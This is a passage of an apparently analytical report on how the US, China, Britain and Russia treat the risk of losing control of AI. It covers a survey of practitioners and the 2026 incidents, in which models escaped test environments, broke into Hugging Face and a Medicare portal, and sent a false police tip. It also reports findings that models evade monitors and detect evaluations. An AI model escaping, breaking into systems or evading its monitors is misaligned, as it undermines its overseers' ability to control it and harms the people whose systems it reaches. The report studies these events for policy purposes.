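Some evidence suggests that Chinese warnings are partly diplomatic. TC260 introduced its first framework as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023 to promote China's ideas abroad. That initiative already included the line that AI should always remain under human control. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports, from the Chinese account of the talks, that Xi repeated the phrase at the White House in September 2026.

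Xi's call for safeguards is also useful to him. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts it with Trump's resistance to curbs, and that contrast makes China look like the responsible power without requiring much of it. A slower race might also help China, because American restrictions limit its access to advanced chips.

Much of the Chinese material, such as emergency plans and technical standards, is written mainly for domestic readers. The standards committee's concern about control became more specific between 2024 and 2025. The Party also has an obvious reason to fear anything powerful that it does not command.

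What a government is willing to give up would be better evidence of how it classes the risk than either set of texts. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. A government that put loss of control first would probably restrict such releases. Beijing has let them continue, perhaps because they win customers and influence abroad. The most likely explanation is that China's civilian experts are sincerely concerned and its leaders have found that concern convenient, but it has not yet outweighed the commercial benefits.

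### Talking to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the statement, but it was a political understanding with no means of verification. It also concerned machines making a human decision, which could happen without any system escaping human control. After Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea in October 2025, the Chinese account listed AI among several promising areas for cooperation, alongside telephone fraud and infectious disease.

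*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the United States and China agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to hold a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials supported the talks because they could show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable, information an intelligence service would also want. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) reports that by September, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting.

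That meeting, in Washington, led to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists as item seven. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Metreweli's appeal for hotlines with China came ten weeks later.

The American and Chinese governments used different names for their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text does not contain it. Under the American definition, an "SI incident" could involve any AI system.

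It is also unclear what either side would have to report. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the channel was for "serious incidents" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a threshold for reporting, a Chinese official who learned that a laboratory had lost track of an AI agent for six hours could reasonably decide that the incident was not serious.

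Economic officials have also played a leading role in the contacts. Bessent spoke for the American side, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September discussions as part of trade consultations. Finance ministries can settle many issues, but they do not command the people who would have to determine whether an incident was caused by an escaped AI system or a cyberattack.

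Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The next day Bessent announced a broader version of the Lima understanding. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. But in the same sentence he said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and he later mentioned only major operations, so the agreement may cover only those. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in 2024. This is Bessent's account, and a text published by both governments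 would be stronger evidence.

Unofficial talks have gone on for longer. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) draws on seven years of meetings between American and Chinese specialists, and the shared concerns it names are AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. These risks come mostly from people misusing AI, and they may be the easiest for rivals to discuss because neither government wants terrorists to get a new virus.

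### Russia

Vladimir Putin told students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but also that AI brought threats that were hard to predict. In an interview in February 2024, he compared AI to gunpowder and said that nobody could stop the research. He thought states would agree on rules once they recognised a threat from AI's uncontrolled development. He seems to have meant unregulated research rather than a system that its makers cannot stop.

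Russia's 2021 National Security Strategy lists AI among the technologies the country should develop and does not mention loss of control. Russia's 2019 national AI strategy discussed "strong" AI, roughly what others call AGI, and acknowledged that it might have negative consequences, but attributed these to social and technological change. More recently, Putin's main worry has been dependence on foreign models.

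The most direct Russian text on the risk is a voluntary code of ethics that leading Russian technology companies signed in October 2021. It includes a clause on supervising recursive self-improvement, which Metreweli called imminent five years later. The companies promised to cooperate against threats from strong AI and accepted that the state should control the use of strong AI. The code does not bind the armed forces.

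Russian diplomats accept that people should control autonomous weapons but argue that each state should decide how. In December 2024, Russia, Belarus and North Korea were the only countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons. Russia is also outside the US–China channel, although Putin was in Shenzhen for the November summit (Stan 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). All the Russian documents predate the incidents of 2026, so official opinion may have changed since.

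### China, America and Britain on the six signs

China does best on the two signs that are easiest to give. Xi has called for human control more consistently than Trump, and TC260 gave loss of control its own entry, which the American threat assessment did not. Britain's closest equivalents are a 2023 paper by government scientists and speeches by McCallum and Metreweli. But both speakers run intelligence services, whereas TC260 is a standards committee.

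It is hard to compare what governments have asked their intelligence agencies to learn about AI. Trump's order to collect information on foreign AI is public, and Metreweli said that MI6 was tracking leaps in capability. China's MSS almost certainly watches American AI laboratories, but it would do so to learn their methods even if it did not fear an accident. Britain has the clearest record on staff and money, because its AI Security Institute studies loss of control openly. The Shanghai laboratory where Wang works also studies the risks of frontier models, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much of its budget goes to that work.

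China's national emergency plan at least covers AI, and China and the United States share an incident channel, which Britain lacks. The three countries differ little in how far they limit their own AI projects. Their leaders have all said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but none of them gave up a system that their armed forces wanted.

Secrecy distorts this comparison most for China. American and British intelligence chiefs regularly explain their thinking in public, whereas China's Ministry of State Security reports to Party leaders in private. If the ministry says nothing in public about uncontrolled AI, that is much weaker evidence that it is unconcerned than the same silence from an American agency would be.

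Two Chinese terms are also easy to misread in translation. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security" and appears in the names of both TC260's "AI Safety Governance Framework" and the Ministry of State Security, so a translator's choice can make the same policy sound like engineering or counter-espionage. Version 2.0 of the framework uses *shikong*, "loss of control", both for AI that escapes human direction and for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the danger is people misusing a model's output. Counting every *shikong* as a warning about uncontrollable machines would make Beijing look more worried about them than it is.

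## What do US national security practitioners say they believe?

In a confidential 2026 survey of 111 US national security practitioners, most saw a real chance that AI would escape human control within ten years, but they worried more about what hostile people would do with it. The survey is useful because threat assessments and directives contain only what an agency is willing to sign, which may differ from what individual officials believe. Its main weaknesses are that most participants already worked on AI policy and that nobody had asked a similar group the same questions before.

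### Who took part

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues published the survey results in *AI and the Future of National Security* in September 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit think tank, ran the survey, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped design the questions. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, also supported the project. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

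The researchers recruited through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. They sent 350 invitations, and 111 people (32%) completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July. The survey had more than 70 questions and took 30 to 50 minutes. The institute offered each participant $150. Sixteen people answered in an interview and the rest answered online.

Of the 111, 87% had served or were still serving in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President, and only 21%, or about 20 people, in an intelligence agency.

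### A one-in-three chance of what?

Participants estimated how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of participants put the probability at 10% or more. A quarter answered 15% or less, and another quarter answered 75% or more. Answers clustered towards the two ends, so few participants may have held a view close to the median.

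The Institute for Security and Technology has sometimes overstated this result. Its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), reports that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", but 33% was the median probability respondents gave, not the share who expected it. Mauro's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control. Someone who gives a one-in-three chance thinks it probably won't happen. Still, that is a very high probability for an event that the US threat assessment covers only in a sentence or two about keeping control.

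It is also unclear what participants had in mind. The survey report describes the question as being about AI that "operates outside human control", while the press release adds "with no way to regain it". Without that addition, a participant could have counted an AI agent that left its test environment for an afternoon before engineers shut it down, which would be a tool failure rather than a threat.

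Answers to other questions suggest that many participants were thinking of a loss of control well short of disaster. Only 26% put the probability of AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more, and most thought the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years was below 1%. Participants generally considered AI much more likely to escape control within ten years than to kill 10 million people before 2050. These views are consistent if they expected most losses of control to be brief, or lasting but not deadly.

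A question in the optional cybersecurity section, which only 42 people answered, was closer to the definition of loss of control. The researchers asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had gone beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. None of the participants were highly confident, 28% were somewhat confident, and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built. The remaining 26%, about 11 people, were not confident or thought it might be impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give some of these figures in their discussion of key findings without mentioning the small sample.

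Participants' median forecast was 2032 for AGI and 2038 for superintelligence, although 20 people said superintelligence would never follow AGI. They disagreed about whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI arrived. 39% were confident that there would be, 39% were sceptical, and only 5% were very confident. In written comments, participants said the government had no process for deciding how to respond to a warning sign of lost control. An intelligence chief who wanted to order collection on the danger would therefore have trouble telling collectors what to look for and finding someone to act on what they found.

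### Enemies came first

Participants also chose the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. Of these participants, 72% chose adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% chose automated disinformation. Security weaknesses in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI were each chosen by 39%.

Disinformation also mostly involves adversaries using AI, and an enemy would be the most likely to exploit a security weakness. The practitioners' priorities therefore resemble those in the official threat assessments. But about four in ten also chose the gradual ceding of agency, which is close to the slow "handover" that Alexandr Wang warned about. This could happen without an enemy being involved or any single system escaping. One participant worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI" and about human skills declining.

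When the researchers asked about military uses, the biggest concern was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could handle, which 62% of respondents put in their top three. Next came lethal systems that make the final decision to kill without human authorisation. Both concerns are hard to classify. For example, a commander might be able to pause a system but not dare to, because the enemy's system would keep going. The system would be working as designed, but people would still have lost much of their control over the battle.

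The 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons mostly feared accidents. Among their top three risks, 62% listed faulty or ambiguous advice from an AI system, and 62% listed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, when officers have only minutes to decide. Both are failures of AI as a tool, although they could kill more people than most other events in the survey.

### How many people are in the "61 percent"?

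The most quoted result is that 61% of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. Respondents were asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050, and the highest probability of catastrophe that society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The 61% comes from comparing each person's two answers, and only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both.

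| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People (approximate) | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| Lower | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to one or both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

The 61% is therefore about 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took part. In its press release, the institute wrote of "a majority of national security experts". The data do not support that claim, but they do not rule it out, because the other 55 people may have been just as worried. If all 55 had put the risk above their limit, the share would have been 80%.

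The nine people in the middle row make the figure harder to interpret because participants chose ranges instead of exact numbers. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" both times might have estimated a risk of 1% and been willing to accept 4%. Without this group, 45% of those who answered both questions clearly put the risk above their own limit.

The limits varied widely. On the second question, 35% would accept a risk of less than 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% said they were too uncertain to choose. Their uncertainty is reasonable, since it is hard to say what chance of 10 million deaths is acceptable in exchange for national advantage. But excluding them leaves only respondents who were comfortable with such calculations.

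The 61% figure also isn't specific to losing control of AI. A catastrophe caused by AI could be a pandemic that terrorists started with a virus a model had helped them design, and participants put adversarial misuse in their top three threats more often than any other. At the launch event, Tkeshelashvili described the result as being about "the risk of humans losing control over AI", but the researchers' account of the question does not limit it to that.

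### What they would forbid and what they would build

Participants agreed most strongly on limits to particular uses. Nearly all (96%) said humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% said AI should not autonomously control the systems that commanders use to direct nuclear forces. Majorities also wanted to forbid AI from starting military action that could escalate a conflict between states (70%), conducting autonomous cyber operations (67%) and using lethal force without human authorisation (56%). A red line against mass surveillance had the least support, at 52%.

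The nuclear limit would restrict the armed forces little. The limit on lethal force would restrict them more, since Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike. A small majority of these practitioners thus favor a stricter rule than the Pentagon's on one of the two issues that it and Anthropic fought over. But they didn't have to give anything up to say so in a confidential survey, and an official who supports the limit there might still sign a contract for a weapon that violates it.

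On the general choice between speed and safety, 38% of participants wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this slightly skewed toward caution, but only about three more people favoured safety than speed. The strength of participants' views is better evidence of caution, since 12% strongly favoured safety and only 2% strongly favoured speed.

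The researchers also asked which kind of AI the country should prioritize developing. Only 10% chose systems that are both highly autonomous and general-purpose, while 28% chose highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose and another 28% chose general-purpose systems with low autonomy. This was the closest any question came to asking whether practitioners want superintelligence as a tool, because a superintelligence would be general by definition and probably highly autonomous. But choosing a different priority is a much weaker position than wanting to stop such systems, and some participants may have thought that companies would build them without the government's help.

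Participants had more faith in testing models before use than in any other safeguard, and about three-quarters rated it effective or highly effective, but they doubted that the government could do it. In its summary of the survey, Cybersecurity Dive highlighted that officials cannot verify what AI companies claim about their products. By the participants' own account, the government would have to get the skills for this testing from the companies it is checking.

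### An environment instead of a tool

Some participants rejected the idea that AI is a tool but did not conclude that it is a threat. One complained that the government treats AI as something to acquire rather than as "a strategic environment that reshapes deterrence, escalation, and decision ...". On this view, agencies already operate in conditions shaped by AI, whether or not they buy it.

Thinking of AI the way a navy thinks of the sea has some appeal for officials who find both "tool" and "threat" too narrow. A navy studies the sea constantly, trains for it and accepts that it will sometimes sink ships, without regarding it as equipment or an enemy. An agency that thought of AI this way might watch for dangers that no adversary intended.

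However, the people who made the suggestion seem to have had competition between states in mind, since they wrote about deterrence, rivals and the speed of decisions. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, wrote the foreword to the survey report. They interpreted the suggestion as a call to reorganise around "a new logic of competition" and to redesign how American forces fight. An agency could do all of that without spending anything on the possibility of losing control of AI. The suggestion also came from some participants' written comments, and the researchers did not put it to a vote.

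### The participants who reject AGI

Several participants objected to basing policy on the ideas of AGI and artificial superintelligence (ASI). One of them wrote, "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy." Others said that companies define the terms to suit themselves and to attract investment. The researchers call this group "a vocal minority" but do not give its size.

They have a good practical argument, because a rule that takes effect when AGI arrives needs a test for its arrival, and there is no agreed test. If officials let the companies define AGI, the companies gain influence over when the rule applies. After the survey closed, Washington decided to call all AI "Super intelligence", which has made the vocabulary even less suitable for drafting rules. Agencies also have to decide now whether to trust their current models. Many participants considered the models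 of mid-2026 error-prone and wanted experts to check the models' output, and one thought the government should not use AI for national security or intelligence decisions at all.

People who reject the terms can still think AI is risky. One participant wrote that people were overestimating the gains from today's AI and "vastly underestimating the risks". An agency could also prepare for loss of control without using either term. The argument is weaker as a reason to ignore growth in capability, because more capable models are harder to test reliably.

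The National Interest (2026) published a different sceptical argument in August, after an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment. The article pointed out that people had lowered the model's safety limits, designed the environment and provided the tool that let it reach the internet, and that these decisions were all "reviewable and preventable". An agency that accepted this would respond much as it does to an air crash, with an investigation and new procedures, which is sensible after most accidents. But the argument explains only how a system got out, not whether anyone could get it back, which matters more for loss of control.

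### How well do 111 people represent the agencies?

The sample probably overstates how worried the national security community is, because people whose jobs don't involve AI, such as logistics officers or analysts of the Russian navy, were unlikely to be invited. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably attracted people who see AI as an important issue. Of the participants, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their current jobs.

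The project's emphasis may have added to the effect, because people who found AI loss of control far-fetched had less reason to spend 50 minutes on the survey. The institute called the project the *AI Risk Barometer* and announced in advance that it would study "a catastrophic AI loss of control scenario". Before the survey began, two of the researchers had also co-written *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which proposed looking for indications and warnings of such a loss.

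Participants' written answers provide some evidence that they were unusual. They agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. If they were right, their colleagues would have given lower numbers.

However, the participants put enemies first, divided evenly over speed and safety, and mostly thought extinction very unlikely, so they did not answer like campaigners. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Most participants put it at less than 1% over five decades, which is closer to the Pentagon's view than to Hubinger's.

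The survey report also gives only combined results for serving and former officials. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, quoted by Mauro, said that many of the participants were still in government and that her organisation had found such people very difficult to reach. But most of the senior people the institute describes have left office. Former officials can be franker, and some now have jobs focused on AI. Serving officials matter more for predicting what agencies will do, because they write the threat assessments and budgets and may be able to assign staff to the problem.

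*Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026) makes about as strong a claim in its headline as the evidence allows. Dozens of people with government experience gave loss of control a probability of at least 10%. Even if they were unusual among officials, their estimates show that concern about uncontrolled AI extends beyond AI companies and campaigners. The proportion of all officials who share this concern is unknown.

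### Was opinion changing?

One survey cannot show whether practitioners were becoming more worried. Researchers would need to ask the same questions again, preferably of the same people. Several participants said they had brought their forecasts forward in recent months, but people often misremember their earlier opinions.

The institute began the survey soon after Anthropic had restricted a model because of its hacking ability. It closed the survey six days before OpenAI disclosed the first of the escapes that became public in July and August, so none of the answers can be a reaction to those disclosures. Tkeshelashvili was sure that the incidents would have influenced the results, and suggested using the survey as a baseline. She may be right, but a participant who already gave a 75% chance had little room to raise that estimate, and a sceptic might have blamed the escapes on careless testing.

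The few other surveys of officers and experts do not fill the gap. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the armed forces choose many of their future generals and admirals. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imaginary system to find out which ones change people's answers. The officers trusted AI more in strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko defines trust here as the belief that a new system will perform as expected.

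Human control mattered to both Lushenko's officers in 2023 and the institute's participants in 2026, but the two studies approached it differently. Lushenko treated control as a technical feature that a system either has or lacks, and did not ask whether people might lose it. Greater concern in 2026 could therefore come from the different questions as easily as from a change of mind. The officers' answers are still useful evidence against the idea that the military wants its systems to be as autonomous as possible.

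Surveys of civilian experts are even harder to compare. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Their threshold for catastrophe was much lower than the 10 million deaths the practitioners were asked to consider, so the results sound far more alarming than the practitioners' estimates. An event could qualify by causing more than $100 billion in financial losses, which a single hurricane can do.

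The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts to look ahead to 2035. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and the practitioners were largely pessimistic about their own agencies too. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. They were predicting how governments would behave, not how likely such an accident was, so someone with almost any view of the danger could have given that answer.

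## What have the incidents of 2026 led governments to do and prepare?

Governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026 mainly by strengthening cyber defences and asking companies for voluntary commitments. Some legislators saw the incidents as warnings about loss of control, and the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. But neither the US nor the UK government has published a plan naming who would stop an AI system if its developer could not.

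### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

The year's first alarm was about how people might misuse a model. Anthropic's new Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking that in April the company gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their own software. Klare writes that the Trump administration also wanted to limit access at first, but experts soon realised that other companies, some of them Chinese, had similar models or would have them before long. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

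The White House prepared an executive order on advanced models, and Trump planned to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives. He cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed a weaker version without a ceremony. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the order's shorter review period "the AI industry's latest victory".

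Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a voluntary review. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together. Trump specified that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing.

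The test covers only cyber ability, so a model that deceived its developers but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. This gap may be smaller than it looks, because an AI system would probably have to be good at hacking to escape and stay free. The NSA's test should therefore identify many of the models most capable of doing so. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the review is meant to let agencies probe models for offensive and defensive cyber uses, so reviewers would not necessarily look for signs that a model might act against its developer's wishes.

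Most of the rest of the order is about protecting networks. Trump gave the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 30 days to make cyber defence a priority. The Treasury also had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it. The service also sees a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattack.

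Supporters and critics of the order both saw its limits. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the review as an "early look" at some powerful models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) says the White House had postponed the harder decision about new rules. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, complained that the order gave no clear guidance on how to deal with identified threats (JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*). The order does not set out what NSA testers should do if they find a model trying to evade its overseers.

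The administration has also gone beyond voluntary measures. The Congressional Research Service reports that by early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities, but does not name the legal basis. This is good evidence that the US government can get a model withdrawn. But the government's concern was apparently hacking again, and such a demand works only if the company can still switch the model off.

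### The break-ins

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes the model as carrying out a task that engineers had given it. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by versions of Claude, and by 9 September it had reported a fourth cybersecurity incident. Other incidents that became public in July and August involved Britain's AI Security Institute and Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

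American legislators reacted first, and some treated the OpenAI break-in as a warning about loss of control. On 23 July, members of the House unveiled a bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. Such a switch would not stop a foreign hacker who runs a model on his own computers, so the sponsors must have been thinking at least partly of systems that their own operators need to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development. Both were still proposals when Biddle described them in late September.

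The models acted outside human direction, but the developers apparently regained control each time, so the incidents were closer to tool failures than to loss of control. Biddle compares them to a test in which a guided missile veers off course, and objects to the idea that they reveal "bad intentions" in a machine. The comparison is fair on intentions, but unlike a stray missile, the models looked for other ways to reach their targets. The break-ins also show how a tool failure could turn into something worse. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers, but if the model had left a working copy on another company's servers, the developer would have needed that company's help to remove it.

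Trump's June order deals poorly with such cases. It tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. That approach works when a criminal directs an agent to hack a bank. But the main American hacking law generally applies to people who act knowingly or intentionally, and a developer whose model breaks into a computer during a test did not clearly intend the break-in.

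The most serious known effect on a government was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not find out until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it. Police in Philadelphia objected to the late disclosure, according to Fortune and The Business Times.

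The Australian and Philadelphia authorities understandably treated these incidents mainly as a company's fault, since each could identify a company that had let its software do something improper and then told the victim late. But such delays would matter much more if an AI system were spreading, because officials who learned of an escape three months later could still punish the developer but would have lost their best chance to contain the system.

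### The Chinese ship

The incident that came closest to armed conflict involved a false intelligence report made using AI, not an AI system escaping. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote that the report circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN published their article on 18 September, and Biddle's article in The Intercept on 28 September is a commentary on it.

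*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which runs the American special forces, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which apparently made it look like ordinary finished analysis.

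Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to its questions.

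This was a tool failure, and the AI was never beyond human control. The chatbot only gave an answer, the analyst decided to circulate it, and officers could stop the operation as soon as they doubted the evidence. People came close to losing control of events because they trusted the AI too much, and the second use of AI made this worse by removing visible signs that the first answer was doubtful.

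The evidence supports the claim of a dangerous near miss better than that of a US–China crisis. Schuler mentions no Chinese reaction, and China might have answered a boarding with a protest rather than force. The anonymous source who spoke of war may have been right, but Biddle goes much further when he writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. His broader and stronger complaint is that politicians and the technology industry were preoccupied with rogue AI while few people asked the same questions of the Pentagon, whose AI nearly caused a confrontation while under direct human supervision.

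The Pentagon announced no change of policy in response to CNN's report. CNN found that different parts of the armed forces used different AI systems and safety procedures, and had no single standard for verifying AI output. By February 2026, at most a few months before the near miss, the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). In their foreword to the practitioner survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner wrote that the Pentagon had already learned from its early AI projects that algorithms fail where the data are dirtiest, testing falls short and the stakes are highest. All three conditions seem to have applied to the ship.

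In the same month, Anthropic said it had stopped someone linked to Iran from using Claude to collect information on American naval forces. A commander following the news in September had recent examples of an enemy exploiting AI, an American officer trusting it too much, and models breaking into networks without instructions. The first two fit existing military routines for security and training, but the third does not.

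### Britain's December results

Britain's AI Security Institute published two findings in December that relate more directly to loss of control. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both OpenAI models had compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. About eight months earlier, in April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network.

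The test favored the models in some ways. The researchers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the researchers had also hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute concluded that the results supported OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. That rating describes what a model can do, and a criminal could exploit the same abilities an escaped model would need.

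The institute's other report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, is about noticing such an escape. When researchers told models to break out of weak simulated environments, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Models have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

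The two findings are more worrying together, because a model that is better at hacking can escape more easily, and weaker monitoring makes it less likely that anyone will notice in time. Neither finding shows that any model wants to escape, since the researchers set these tasks. Blaise Metreweli of MI6 gave her Doha speech four days after the hacking results appeared. The institute can only warn ministers and companies.

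### An accord and a task force

The White House's main public response after the summer was an agreement with the industry. On 29 September, the day he renamed AI, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), making voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

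These are remedies for poor corporate governance. The break-ins happened during tests that companies ran, so good internal controls could have helped. An auditor, for example, might have noticed that a test environment was too weak. But audits take place before or after an emergency, and a board's instructions only help if the people receiving them still control the system.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force is meant to put the accord into practice, and under the plan the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, may allow companies to set up their own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026). Clayton's involvement could give the intelligence agencies a reason to learn about failures in American laboratories,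 even though their remit is mainly foreign. But his announced role is closer to that of a financial regulator supervising an industry body, which would not by itself give him the power to shut anything down.

### Contingency planning before the incidents

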